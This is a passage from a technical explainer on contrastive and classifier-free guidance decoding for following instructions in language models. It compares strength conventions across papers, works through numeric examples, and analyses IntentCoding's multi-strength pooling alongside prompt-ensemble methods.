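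*CONCOR* shows how to calculate the strength a given step needs. When token A competes with token B, amplification shifts the gap between them in A's favour by α(Δ(A) − Δ(B)). In the main-course example, "lentil" trails "chicken" by 1.0 and its signal is 1.5 higher, so "lentil" scores higher once α exceeds about 0.67. If B has the larger signal, raising α only helps B. This helps explain a mixed result in the same study's comparison of contrastive methods on questions about images. Greater strength improved the methods whose signal usually favoured the right answer and harmed others whose signal was large but more often wrong.

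### One rule, several notations

Most published methods use this rule with a different symbol for the strength. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) took it from image generation and used a weight γ = 1 + α. The anchoring strength ω in SPA and the adherence level in *DIAL* also equal 1 + α. For Instructive Decoding, α = ε/(1 − ε).

| Source | Symbol | Strength α | Values used or recommended | The same values as α |
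|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and Zhang (SPA) | ω | ω − 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Kim and colleagues (Instructive Decoding) | ε | ε/(1 − ε) | 0.3 | 0.43 |
| Sanchez and colleagues | γ | γ − 1 | 1.5 on most benchmarks, 3 for system prompts | 0.5 and 2 |
| Fang and colleagues | α | the same | 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2 | 0 to 1 |
| Dong and colleagues | α | the same | 0.5 to 1 as a start, up to 2 against the assistant's habits | 0.5 to 2 |
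| *DIAL* | α | level − 1 | 0.5 to 2 | −0.5 to 1 |

Papers use the same letter for different things, which can mislead anyone copying a setting. In *DIAL*, α = 1 means ordinary prompting, while for Fang and colleagues it means adding the whole signal once. Mu and colleagues use γ for the strength and α for a cut-off for improbable tokens. Strength also doesn't rise evenly with ε, since ε = 0.5 corresponds to a strength of 1 and ε = 0.67 to a strength of 2. Instructive Decoding also changes the temperature, which affects the scores that beam search adds up.

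Even after conversion, the same strength can have different effects, because the size of the signal depends on the reference prompt. Dong and colleagues tested five models as assistants that had to stay within one field. With the default system prompt as the reference and strengths of 0, 1 and 2, three models did best at 2, one at 1 and one at 0. With the negative prompt as the reference, all five did best at 3, the highest strength tested. A recommended strength is therefore useful only if the reference prompt is reported with it.

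### What the strength means in probabilities

Written in probabilities, with p for the full prompt and p̃ for the reference, the rule becomes

p_α(v) ∝ p(v) × [p(v)/p̃(v)]^α

The ratio in brackets measures how strongly the token is evidence for the instruction, in the sense of Bayes' theorem. The rule multiplies the token's ordinary probability by this ratio raised to the power α. Setting α to 1 treats the instruction as if a second, independent source had repeated it, and setting α to 0.5 gives that repetition half the weight.

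Sanchez and colleagues derive their version from the goal of favouring whole texts that are likely to have come from the prompt. They then split the formula into a product over tokens. The split isn't exact, because at each step the model has to rescale the new probabilities to add up to one, and the scaling factor depends on the text already written. To illustrate the difference, suppose the model can write only three answers and α is 1.

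| Answer | With the no-meat sentence | Without it | Amplified word by word | Amplified as a whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grilled steak | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| grilled aubergine | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| spiced lentils | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.26 |

The first word carries no signal, because "grilled" and "spiced" are equally likely with and without the instruction. Amplifying word by word therefore leaves that choice at 50:50, while amplifying whole texts would favour "grilled", since "grilled aubergine" is the best evidence for the instruction. Working word by word does no harm here and produces slightly fewer steaks. The difference matters more for instructions about the whole answer, such as an exact length or a price at the end, because an early word's signal reflects how the model would ordinarily continue from there, without the amplification still to come.

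### The 2023 study and its successors

Guidance in image generation first used a separate classifier to push the picture towards its caption. Classifier-free guidance instead compared the image model's own predictions with and without the caption, which required special training. Sanchez and colleagues argued that language models need no such training because they already handle text with its beginning cut off. In their main tests, the reference prompt was just the last token of the original.

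"Stay on Topic with Classifier-Free Guidance" tested 15 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA families on nine standard benchmarks, with the amplification strength γ set to 1.5. The largest gains came on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA rose from 73.6% to 81.3%, above the 77.9% scored by Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters. LAMBADA suits the method unusually well because the missing word depends on the whole passage, and the subtraction lowers the scores of words that merely fit the token before them.

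However, all 15 models did worse on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. All four LLaMA models also lost 1.3 to 3.3 points on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and TriviaQA (general knowledge). The paper names WinoGrande and the harder half of a science test as its only exceptions, and offers no explanation for them. These benchmarks test whether a model finds the right answer, which is only loosely related to following instructions.

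On HumanEval's programming tasks, the gains were small and peaked at low values of γ. CodeGen with 350 million parameters solved 11.0% of tasks at the first attempt without guidance, 11.8% at γ = 1.1 and 8.6% at γ = 2. The 2-billion version rose from 19.5% without guidance to 20.9% at γ = 1.5, then fell to 16.5% at γ = 2. (The paper prints identical figures for the 6-billion version, presumably by mistake.) With 100 attempts per task, the share of tasks that the smallest model solved at least once fell from 22.0% without guidance to 18.3% at γ = 1.5.

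Two larger models, WizardLM-30B and Guanaco-65B, had to reason through arithmetic problems before answering. Low amplification weights produced more answers in the required format and more correct answers. High weights kept the format good but reduced accuracy, which would not have been visible from format alone.

The experiment closest to instruction following used a chatbot, GPT4All-J, with 25 system prompts, such as one demanding sad responses, and took the chatbot's default system prompt as the reference. For each of 1,740 combinations of system prompt and question, the researchers generated one answer without guidance and one with a random weight from 1 to 6. In a blind comparison, 71 people cast 611 votes. Guided answers did best at following the system prompt at γ = 3, where voters preferred them 75% of the time. Relevance to the user's question was about even at that weight, at 52%,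 and began to suffer only at γ = 4. If the votes were spread evenly, each weight received about 100, so the 75% has a margin of error of roughly 8 points, which leaves a clear preference for guidance but doesn't show exactly which weight is best.

Sanchez and colleagues also measured how guidance changes the probabilities, using Falcon-7B and about 33,000 examples. At γ = 1.5, the average entropy of the next token fell from 5.4 to 4.7, close to that of the version of Falcon trained to follow instructions. The lower entropy leaves nucleus sampling fewer tokens to draw from. Guidance and instruction training favoured largely different tokens, although the researchers had expected guidance to imitate the training. Guidance also reordered the top tokens to some extent, which changing the temperature cannot do.

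The study's best-known claim is that guidance improves a model as much as doubling its size. Guidance runs the model twice, which takes about as much computation as running a model twice as large once. The researchers found no significant difference between guidance and the larger model on five of the nine benchmarks. Guidance did better on two, and the larger model did better on the other two. This is weak evidence that the two are equally good, because the tests may have had too little data to detect a difference.

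Mu and colleagues later applied guidance to chat models with realistic system prompts. They trained their own version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, partly with DPO, a technique that uses pairs of good and bad answers. The table compares their version with the original on two tests. System-IFEval puts checkable constraints in the system prompt, and the distractor test fills the conversation with examples of unrelated tasks.

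| γ | Strength α | System-IFEval, original | Distractors, original | System-IFEval, DPO version | Distractors, DPO version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 66.6 | 63.3 | 84.0 | 81.3 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 75.3 | 72.2 | 83.6 | 82.7 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 85.1 | 82.1 |
| 2.0 | 1 | 75.1 | 76.8 | 83.4 | 83.9 |

For the original model, a strength of 0.2 gave most of the possible gain on System-IFEval, and the scores from 0.2 to 1 were within the margin of error of about 4 points. The DPO version's score hardly changed. It was already higher without guidance than the original model's score at any strength, and the extra training had probably fixed many of the failures that guidance would have fixed.

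On a benchmark where users try to make the model break its rules, amplification barely changed even the original model's score. The score rose from 62.3% to at most 64.0% when the reference prompt omitted only the rules, and fell to 60.7% at γ = 2 when the reference prompt omitted the whole system prompt.

### How a fixed strength behaves

For every model and benchmark Tian and Zhang tuned, performance rose to a single peak as the strength increased, then declined. The best strength varied with both the model and the benchmark. On HumanEval, it was 0.05 for the 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder, 0.28 for the 6.7-billion version and 0.60 for CodeLlama. On MBPP, another set of short Python tasks, it was 0.20 for CodeLlama.

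A strength tuned on one of these benchmarks still helped on the other, raising scores by an average of 2.0 points on HumanEval and 2.5 on MBPP, compared with 4.4 and 2.9 for strengths tuned on the benchmark itself. But a strength tuned on one model barely changed the other models' scores, with an average change of −0.3 points on HumanEval and +0.4 on MBPP.

This seems to contradict their advice that ω = 1.25, a strength of 0.25, works in all settings. Both can be true if the main danger is overshooting, since 0.25 is at or below the peak in most cases, while CodeLlama's 0.60 is far past the peak of the small DeepSeek-Coder. In one comparison, a preset strength equal to the average of the tuned ones gained 5.0 points, while individual tuning gained 7.7. Both figures appear to come from runs that amplified only after the ordinary program had failed its tests, so a bad strength could not break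 a program that was already correct.

Fang and colleagues also tried fixed strengths on CodeConstraints. CodeLlama did best at 1.0 and Qwen2.5-Coder at 0.8, both well above the values for SPA. The reported optimum for CodeLlama with 7 billion parameters therefore ranges from 0.20 to 1.0, depending on the task and on how the researchers masked the instruction. The true optimum on CodeConstraints may be higher still, since 1.0 is the top of the range that Fang and colleagues normally use. The difference between 0.8 and 1.0 is less reliable, because the hardest level of CodeConstraints has only 100 problems. To deal with the uncertainty, Fang and colleagues use several strengths at once.

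With system prompts, the decline after the peak can be steep. When Dong and colleagues raised the strength from 0 to 1, strict accuracy on IFEval improved in all five models, by between 1.1 and 8.5 points. These gains average 3.1 points, although their text gives 5.2. At a strength of 2, four of the five models did worse than with ordinary decoding, by 2.7 to 5.9 points. The fifth, Llama 3.1 8B, was still 4.9 points above ordinary decoding, down from 8.5 at a strength of 1.

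Stronger amplification helped more when the instruction opposed the model's default behaviour. Qwen2.5-14B still got 91% of arithmetic problems right under ordinary decoding when told to answer like a weak student. Amplification reduced this to 31.5% at a strength of 1 and 11% at 2, as intended. Dong and colleagues therefore advise starting between 0.5 and 1 and going higher only if the model still doesn't follow the prompt. Their rule of thumb is that the more a behaviour conflicts with being a helpful, capable and neutral assistant, the more strength it needs. The rule fits their results except for the smallest Qwen model, which did best without amplification when it had to stay within one field.

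The best wording for an instruction also depends on the strength. Dong and colleagues wrote the IFEval constraints in five ways and tested them, apparently on Qwen2.5-7B, judging by the matching scores. Under ordinary decoding, a plain list scored highest, at 63.8%, and full sentences scored lowest, at 56.8%. At a strength of 1 the order reversed, with full sentences at 68.6% and the list at 65.0%. A developer who chooses the best prompt under ordinary decoding and then tunes the strength could therefore end up with the worst wording for amplified decoding.

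### Keeping implausible tokens out

As α grows, the ordinary probabilities matter less, and the token with the largest signal is eventually chosen even if it makes no sense. Suppose the main-course example has a fifth token, "herbivore", with a probability of one in a thousand with the no-meat sentence and one in a million without it. "I suggest the herbivore" is a bad answer, but the word is strong evidence that the prompt included the no-meat sentence.

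| Next token | Ordinary probability | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1 with a threshold of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chicken | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| beef | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| lentil | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| mushroom | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| herbivore | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0 |

The rule multiplies the weight of "herbivore" by 1,000^α, where α is the strength. This factor is about 32 at a strength of 0.5 and 1,000 at a strength of 1. Greedy decoding would choose "herbivore" at a strength of 1, and at a strength of 2 the word would have more than 99% of the probability.

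Real signals contain such tokens. Sanchez and colleagues list the tokens with the largest signal at each step of a story that begins "The dragon flew over Paris, France". After "Notre", the top five were, in order, "Basil", "Mos", "Cathedral", "Mosque" and "Eugene". The model wrote "Dame", which was not on the list, presumably because it was almost certain with or without the prompt and its signal was therefore close to zero.

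A plausibility threshold removes these tokens before the choice. Mu and colleagues keep a token v only if

p(v) ≥ β × (probability of the most likely token)

where p is the ordinary probability under the full prompt and β is 0.1. In the example the limit is 0.046, so "herbivore" drops out, "mushroom" just stays in and "lentil" wins. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold departs from the probabilistic reading of guidance. They tried several values and report modest gains.

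The threshold also limits what amplification can achieve. If "chicken" had a probability of 0.90 and "lentil" 0.05, a β of 0.1 would exclude "lentil" however strong the amplification. This is most likely to matter in models that concentrate their probability on one token, as many chat models do. In these models, the threshold can exclude the correction the developer wants, and a lower β may work better.

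A threshold that discards unlikely tokens can also distort a comparison. *CONCOR* tested four contrastive methods with and without such a threshold, keeping the contrast itself the same. All four mentioned fewer objects that were not in the picture when the threshold was on. Some of the benefit credited to contrast may therefore come from discarding unlikely tokens. Without contrast, the threshold has no effect on greedy decoding, because the most likely token always passes. It can affect random sampling, so a fair test there applies the same threshold to the ordinary method.

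When Tian and Zhang combined SPA with beam search, ranking partial texts by the amplified scores brought no improvement, which they attribute to amplified noise among unlikely tokens. They solved this by using the amplified scores to propose the next tokens and ranking the resulting texts by their original probabilities.

### Strengths that vary by token

A single strength treats every token alike, whether or not the model is sure of it. Tian and Zhang propose replacing it with

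ω_t = λ(1 − p_t)

where p_t is the ordinary probability of token t and λ is a constant. The method multiplies each token's signal by its own ω_t and adds the result to the logit, so here ω_t plays the part of α and not of 1 + α. In the main-course example with λ = 1, "chicken" gets a strength of 0.54 and "lentil" one of 0.83. That is just enough to put "lentil" ahead, at 2.01 against 1.86.

The scheme is proposed as a way to make SPA more stable and avoid tuning, but λ still needs a value, and no test results are reported. The scheme also gives the most strength to the least likely tokens, so "herbivore" would still win without a threshold.

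The other difficulty is that logits have no fixed zero. Adding the same number to all the reference logits leaves the reference probabilities unchanged. With a single strength, it also leaves the amplified probabilities unchanged, but with a separate strength for each token, it changes them. If all the reference logits in the example were higher by 1, "chicken" would end at 1.32 and "lentil" at 1.18, which would put "chicken" ahead. Converting both sets of logits to log probabilities before subtracting stops the result from depending on this arbitrary constant.

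More recent methods choose the strength based on the model's state. *DIAL* learns during training how large a correction to make at each token, and makes none where its internal test for the instruction already passes. At every step, Fang and colleagues find the best token at each of several strengths and keep these tokens as candidates. Tian and Zhang mention scoring each part of the prompt for relevance to the current step and amplifying it accordingly, but leave this to future work.

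### Tuning the strength on held-out prompts

No published value can replace a measurement on the model and prompts in question. A workable procedure has seven steps.

1. Check the code with greedy decoding. A strength of 0 must reproduce the ordinary output exactly, and a strength of −1 must reproduce the output of the reference prompt. Switch off any plausibility threshold for the second check.

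2. Split the prompts into a tuning set and a test set, and keep variants of the same prompt on the same side. Tian and Zhang tuned on a fifth of the tasks and tested on the rest, then rotated the fifths. When they tuned and tested on the same complete set, the gains came out about 20% larger, which gives an idea of how much a missing split can flatter a method.

3. Try strengths of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 with two or three wordings of the instruction. Add 1.5 and 2 if the instruction goes against the assistant's habits or the score is still rising at 1.

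4. Score compliance and the quality of the answer separately, since the first can hold up while the second falls.

5. Choose the lowest strength whose compliance is within the margin of error of the best. With 200 prompts and compliance around 70%, the standard error is about 3 points, so small differences between neighbouring strengths mean little. Comparing the strengths prompt by prompt gives a sharper picture than comparing averages. If the best strength jumps around between parts of the tuning set, a modest preset such as 0.25 is safer than the apparent peak.

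6. Run the chosen strength with and without a plausibility threshold of 0.1. If the application samples at random, also run ordinary sampling with the same threshold.

7. Run the final setting once on the test set, next to ordinary decoding with the wording that suits it best. Repeat the tuning whenever the model or the reference prompt changes. For a new task on the same model, the old strength is a reasonable place to start.

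## Combining several strengths in one run

A tuned strength suits one model and one reference prompt, and it stays the same at every step. Fang and colleagues' IntentCoding, released in February 2026 and published that July in the Findings of the ACL, instead uses six strengths at every step. It adjusts the logits at each strength, collects the top token from each result, and uses beam search to choose among these tokens.

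### The algorithm

For each partial text, the model runs once with the full prompt and once with the masked prompt, in the same batch. Simple arithmetic on the two resulting sets of logits gives all six adjusted sets, so extra strengths need no extra runs of the model. In the pseudocode below, B is the beam size, which Fang and colleagues set to four in their main experiments.

```
strengths = [0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0]
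beams = [(empty text, total 0)]

repeat until every text has ended or reached the length limit:
    expanded = []
    for each (text, total) in beams:
        if text has ended:
            add (text, total) to expanded
            continue
        z     = logits after the full prompt and text
        z_ref = logits after the masked prompt and text
        votes = {}
        for each α in strengths:
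            p = softmax(z + α · (z − z_ref))
            v = token with the highest p
            append p(v) to votes[v]
        for each token v in votes:
            pooled = average of votes[v]
            add (text + v, total + log(pooled)) to expanded
    beams = the B entries of expanded with the highest totals

return the text with the highest total
```

The pooling happens in the inner loops. If the same token comes out on top at several strengths, it becomes a single candidate, and its score is the average of its probabilities at those strengths:

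p̄(v) = (1/|S(v)|) × Σ p_α(v), summed over the strengths α in S(v)

S(v) is the set of strengths at which v is the top token, and |S(v)| is the number of strengths in that set. If one token is on top at two strengths and another at the remaining four, the first token's score is an average of two probabilities and the second's is an average of four.

The paper says that the search keeps the texts with the highest cumulative log-probabilities, but doesn't specify which probabilities. The paper attaches a pooled score to every candidate, so the pseudocode adds the logarithms of those scores. Tian and Zhang used the original probabilities for this ranking to avoid noise in the amplified scores. IntentCoding is less exposed to that noise because a token enters the search only if it is the most probable one at some strength.

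### The four even numbers, step by step

The example of the four positive even numbers shows how the pooling works. DeepSeek-Coder's function rejected odd inputs but began its loops at 1, so it gives the wrong answer for only two inputs, 4 and 6, which it accepts as 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 and 1 + 1 + 1 + 3. The whole error is the choice of "1" instead of "2" as the starting value. If all four loops began at 2, the function would be right for every n, even with odd numbers still in the loops, because every even number from 8 upwards is a sum of four positive even numbers.

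The task description lowered the value of "1" from 0.419 to 0.407 and raised that of "2" from 0.242 to 0.359. Treating these values as probabilities and taking logarithms gives a signal of −0.029 for "1" and +0.394 for "2". "2" trails by 0.125 and gains 0.423 for each unit of strength, so it takes the lead at

α = 0.125/0.423 ≈ 0.30

The scores also depend on the other tokens, whose probabilities sum to 0.234 with the description and 0.339 without it. The table is calculated on the assumption that the description changed each of these probabilities by the same factor.

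| Strength | "1" | "2" | All other tokens | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.407 | 0.359 | 0.234 | "1" |
| 0.2 | 0.400 | 0.384 | 0.215 | "1" |
| 0.4 | 0.393 | 0.410 | 0.197 | "2" |
| 0.6 | 0.384 | 0.436 | 0.180 | "2" |
| 0.8 | 0.374 | 0.463 | 0.164 | "2" |
| 1.0 | 0.363 | 0.489 | 0.148 | "2" |

The pooled score of "1" is 0.404, the average of 0.407 and 0.400. For "2", it is 0.450, the average of the last four values in its column. With a beam of one, the method therefore writes "2". A larger beam keeps both versions, with totals of −0.91 and −0.80 for this step, and later tokens can still reverse their order.

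The result does not depend much on the assumptions. If the other tokens are left out, so that "1" and "2" share all the probability, their scores rise to 0.52 and 0.54, and "2" stays ahead. If the published values were logits, as they are labelled, the lead would change at a strength of 0.37, and the same four strengths would favour "2".

### Which tokens can become candidates

Before the softmax, a token v has the score z(v) + αΔ(v), where z(v) is the ordinary logit, α is the strength and Δ(v) is the instruction signal. Each token's score is a straight line in α, and two different lines cross at most once, so any two tokens change order at most once as the strength rises.

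A token therefore can't lead at a strength of 0.2, lose the lead at 0.4 and regain it at 0.6. Any token that leads does so over a single unbroken range of strengths, and as the strength increases, each new leader has a larger signal than the one before. If the same token leads at both 0 and 1, it also leads everywhere in between, so a program with a beam of one can skip the strengths between them.

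The different strengths probably give the same next token at most steps. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, Instructive Decoding changed only about 7% of the tokens. Those experiments used a different contrast at a single strength, but if the rate were similar here, a program of 200 tokens would have some 14 places with more than one candidate. Everywhere else, IntentCoding extends each partial text by a single token. Ordinary beam search can branch at every step, including at choices unrelated to the instruction, such as the name of a variable.

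In the main-course example, ordinary decoding with a beam of two kept "chicken" and "beef" and ended with "beef stew". In IntentCoding, "beef" never becomes a candidate, because "chicken" scores higher at every strength up to 1. "Chicken" scores highest at the four strengths from 0 to 0.6 and gets a pooled score of 0.399, while "lentil" scores highest at 0.8 and 1 and gets 0.384.

With a beam of one, the method would still write "chicken" and break the instruction, although a fixed strength of 0.8 or 1 would have followed it. A beam of two keeps both words. If the instruction has no effect on the second word, "soup" follows "lentil" with probability 0.90 and "curry" follows "chicken" with probability 0.40, as before. "Lentil soup" then scores 0.384 × 0.90 = 0.35 and "chicken curry" scores 0.399 × 0.40 = 0.16. The wider beam corrects the pooling error only because "lentil" has a more predictable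 continuation. If several words had been equally likely to follow "lentil", "chicken" could have won.

With a maximum strength of 1, a token that would take the lead only at 1.3 never enters the search, however wide the beam. That maximum may be enough for the programming tasks of Fang and colleagues, though CodeLlama did best at exactly that value. For system prompts that oppose an assistant's habits, where Dong and colleagues went up to 2, the list would have to include higher strengths. Six values can also miss a token that leads only in a narrow band between two of them, although such a token is unlikely to have been the clear choice.

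### What the average rewards

The pooling formula from Fang and colleagues doesn't guarantee an advantage to tokens with robust support across different degrees of amplification, although they write that it favours such tokens. Dividing by |S(v)| removes the number of strengths from the score, so a token that leads at five strengths has no advantage over one that leads at a single strength with the same probability. A token that leads at only one strength wins if its probability there is higher than the other token's average.

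This can happen when an instruction leaves several good options. For example, the model might assign almost all the probability to "chicken" without the no-meat sentence, and adding that sentence might make three meatless dishes plausible.

| Next token | Probability with the no-meat sentence | Probability without it |
|---|---|---|
| chicken | 0.50 | 0.9970 |
| lentil | 0.20 | 0.0012 |
| mushroom | 0.15 | 0.0009 |
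| tofu | 0.15 | 0.0009 |

"Chicken" leads only at a strength of 0, with a probability of 0.50. "Lentil" leads from 0.2 upwards, with probabilities of 0.30, 0.36, 0.39, 0.40 and 0.40, an average of 0.37. With a beam of one, IntentCoding writes "chicken". At a strength of 1, the three meatless dishes have a combined probability of 99.7%, but it is split between them and none reaches 0.50. Many choices in programs are similar, since several function names or loop types can satisfy the same constraint.

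The opposite error is also possible. In the previous section's example, "herbivore" is the top token only at a strength of 1, with a probability of 0.42. "Chicken" leads at four strengths, with an average probability of 0.39, and "lentil" leads at a strength of 0.8, with a probability of 0.30. Averaging therefore selects "herbivore" because of a single setting that a cautious user would have avoided. A plausibility threshold, applied before the six top tokens are collected, would remove "herbivore".

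Two other rules would be just as easy to program. One adds up a token's probabilities at the strengths where it leads and divides by six instead of by |S(v)|, so the other strengths count as zero. The other averages the token's probability over all six strengths, whether or not it leads.

| Example | Token | Strengths at which it leads | IntentCoding's average | Sum divided by six | Average over all six |
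|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | "1" | 2 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| | "2" | 4 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Main course | chicken | 4 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| | lentil | 2 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Three meatless dishes | chicken | 1 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| | lentil | 5 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Main course with "herbivore" | chicken | 4 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| | herbivore | 1 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

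Both alternatives choose "lentil" over "chicken" when there are three meatless dishes, and both reject "herbivore". Neither helps in the original main-course example, where "chicken" leads over most of the range. The strengths at which a token leads are always adjacent, so counting them mostly measures how early the lead changes. If it changes below 0.5, the token with the larger signal gets the majority, and if it changes later, the ordinary choice does. The majority therefore depends partly on the chosen range. Extending the strengths to 2 would give "lentil" the majority in the main-course example.

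Evidence from a related problem suggests that the count can matter a lot. Self-consistency, a method for questions with a short final answer, has a model work through the same question many times and takes the most common answer. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) generated 40 solutions per question and compared several ways of pooling them. The table gives the accuracy of each pooling method with PaLM-540B on two sets of school arithmetic problems and one set of common-sense questions. The weights are the probabilities of the solutions, adjusted for length.

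| Way of choosing the answer | GSM8K | SVAMP | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solution by greedy decoding | 56.5 | 79.0 | 79.0 |
| Majority vote | 74.4 | 86.6 | 80.7 |
| Weighted sum | 74.1 | 86.8 | 80.7 |
| Weighted average | 22.1 | 40.5 | 52.1 |

The weighted average divides each answer's total weight by the number of solutions that reached it, just as IntentCoding divides by |S(v)|. It did far worse than not pooling at all. Wang and colleagues found that the model gave its solutions very similar probabilities, whether they were right or wrong. Nearly all the useful information was therefore in the count, which averaging removes, so a wrong answer reached once could beat a right one reached thirty times.

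Later methods still count how many outputs agree. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) reviews the ways of pooling several outputs and notes that they define agreement differently but all depend on collective support. A method can also weight votes by confidence. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) works out an idealised case with two possible answers and n samples. A plain majority vote needs more than n/2 correct samples, while a vote that gives correct answers double weight needs only more than n/3.

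The comparison is limited because the 40 solutions were separate attempts that could each go wrong in their own way, while the six top tokens in IntentCoding come from the same two sets of logits. Agreement between neighbouring strengths is therefore almost automatic, and is much weaker evidence than agreement between separate attempts. There are also rarely more than two or three candidates, so a fluke winner is less likely. With only two serious contenders, the token that leads at more strengths usually also has the higher average probability, because its probability grows as the strength moves away from the point where the lead changes.

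Dividing by six also has a drawback in a larger beam. In the even-numbers example, it would lower the score of "2" from 0.45 to 0.30 only because the strengths gave different results at this step. A text with many such steps would rank below one in which the instruction never made a difference. IntentCoding's average avoids this penalty, but its scores can add up to more than one. If "A" falls from 0.9 at a strength of 0 to 0.1 at a strength of 1, and "B" does the reverse, each gets a pooled score of 0.77. The totals in the beam are then not the log-probabilities of any distribution, and a text gains a slight advantage from such steps. For a beam of one, where only the choice of the next token matters, replacing the average with the sum is worth testing and takes one changed line.

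### What the beam and the ensemble each add

IntentCoding both amplifies the instruction and searches more widely than greedy decoding. Fang and colleagues separated the two effects by varying the beam size on the 100 hardest CodeConstraints problems. Qwen2.5-Coder solved 46% with greedy decoding, 63% with IntentCoding and a beam of one, and 65% with IntentCoding and a beam of four. So 17 of the 19 points gained came without any wider search, and the other two points amount to two problems. The 17-point gain is about two and a half times its standard error, even if the results are treated as independent, ignoring that both methods were tested on the same problems.

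Ordinary beam search, which has no amplification, lowered Qwen2.5-Coder's score to 35% with a beam of four, while IntentCoding's results stayed high and stable as the beam grew. One of the paper's sample tasks is to produce a set of exactly 99 integers, none smaller than n. Greedy decoding produced a recursive function that adds n to the result for n − 1, so the values are too small. Beam search produced `set(range(n, n + 100))`, which meets the minimum but contains 100 integers, and then added unrelated test code. IntentCoding's program adds consecutive integers, starting from n, until the set has 99.

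With a beam of one, every token that IntentCoding outputs is the top token at one of the six strengths, so the method is equivalent to greedy decoding with a strength that changes from step to step. Because it averages across strengths, it tends to follow the ones that make the model most confident. This is a reasonable way to vary the strength, though it is not the same as favouring tokens with broad support across strengths. Varying the strength may explain how the ensemble could beat every fixed strength, since a strength of 1 may be right at the step where the program sets the length of a list and harmful at the next step.

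Fang and colleagues report that the ensemble beat the best fixed strength for each of their three models, and that it did so in almost all cases even with a beam of one. The comparison with a beam of one is more informative because the paper's wording suggests that the fixed strengths ran without a wider beam, in which case the full method had an additional advantage. Testing a fixed strength with a beam of four would show how much of the difference is due to the ensemble.

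Fang and colleagues' main results include an exception. On the same 100 problems, SPA solved 69% with Qwen2.5-Coder, compared with 65% for IntentCoding. This contradicts the general claim that the ensemble outperforms the best single strength, but it doesn't show that a fixed strength is better, because SPA also masks the prompt differently and a gap of four problems is well within the margin of error. SPA's strength came from a grid search, and Fang and colleagues report the best configuration, apparently chosen on the test problems, which inflates SPA's score. For the other two models, IntentCoding was ahead of SPA by 9 and 10 points, again helped by a wider beam.

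The ensemble is useful in practice because it performed nearly as well as a tuned strength, or better, without any tuning. Users still have to choose the range of strengths, their spacing and the beam size. But a poor choice of these settings probably does less harm than a poor fixed strength, because the candidates always include the top tokens from ordinary decoding and from decoding at full strength.

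### Averaging over several wordings

An older kind of ensemble combines different prompts. *M-Ped* (Guo, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives a model the same request in several wordings, averages the full probability distributions at every step and chooses the next token from the average. For programming tasks, the second wording only added the heading "This is a good code." above the original prompt.

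The gains were small. A 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama solved 32.1% of HumanEval tasks at the first attempt with the original prompt, 30.7% with the second and 33.1% with both. The original prompt's results ranged from 28% to 39% over ten runs, so the one-point gain could easily be chance. The share of tasks solved at least once in ten attempts varied much less between runs, so its rise from 67.2% to 68.1% is more reliable. A 13-billion-parameter version gained about two points on both measures. Adding a third wording of the prompt hardly changed the results, and a fourth lowered them slightly.

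Averaging over several wordings of an instruction can reduce the effect of quirks in any one phrasing, but it can't make the instruction stronger than its most effective wording, because an average lies between its lowest and highest members. If the best wording gives "lentil" a probability of 0.17, the average can't exceed 0.17. Amplification, the other kind of ensemble, can exceed it because it extends the difference between two prompts beyond the full prompt. At a strength of 1, it raised "lentil" from 0.17 to 0.41.

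The methods also consider different candidates. Suppose one wording gives "stew" 0.5, "soup" 0.4 and "pie" 0.1, and another gives "stew" 0.1, "soup" 0.4 and "pie" 0.5. The average selects "soup", which ranked second both times. IntentCoding's pooling would consider only "stew" and "pie" from the same distributions. Averaging whole distributions is therefore better at finding compromises, because collecting only the top tokens excludes any option that no wording ranked first.

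Beam search seems to provide some of the same benefit as averaging. Guo and colleagues scored English-to-Chinese translations by how closely their wording matched a reference translation. With nucleus sampling, the ensemble scored 18.9 and the better single prompt 17.4, but with beam search the gap shrank to 18.5 against 18.4. In translation to German with beam search, the ensemble only equalled the better prompt. IntentCoding's gain held up with a beam of four, which fits the idea that amplification adds something that searching ordinary probabilities can't find.

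One can also combine the finished texts. *Improving Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Multi-Prompt* (2024) generates candidates from many prompts and keeps the one that agrees best with the others according to a measure of quality. A prompt that does poorly on average can still supply the best text for a particular input. The method requires such a measure and many complete outputs. On a text-simplification test, Guo and colleagues found that selecting among 50 outputs raised a single prompt's score from 75.1 to 77.0. Averaging two wordings without selection scored 77.2, and using both methods together scored 77.7.

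### Different strengths for different parts of the prompt

IntentCoding applies several strengths to one signal. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) instead splits the prompt into parts and gives each part's signal its own fixed strength. It addresses a different problem, which is getting a model to answer a question from a passage even when the passage contradicts what the model learned in training. The full prompt contains a directive ("Answer the question using the passage"), the passage, the question and a sentence about the format of the answer.

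Their method, factorized contrastive decoding, uses two reference prompts. One replaces the directive with its opposite, which tells the model to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge. The other keeps the directive but contains a passage from an unrelated example. With ℓ for the log probabilities under the full prompt, and ℓ_D and ℓ_E for those under the changed directive and the changed passage (the evidence), the score of a token is

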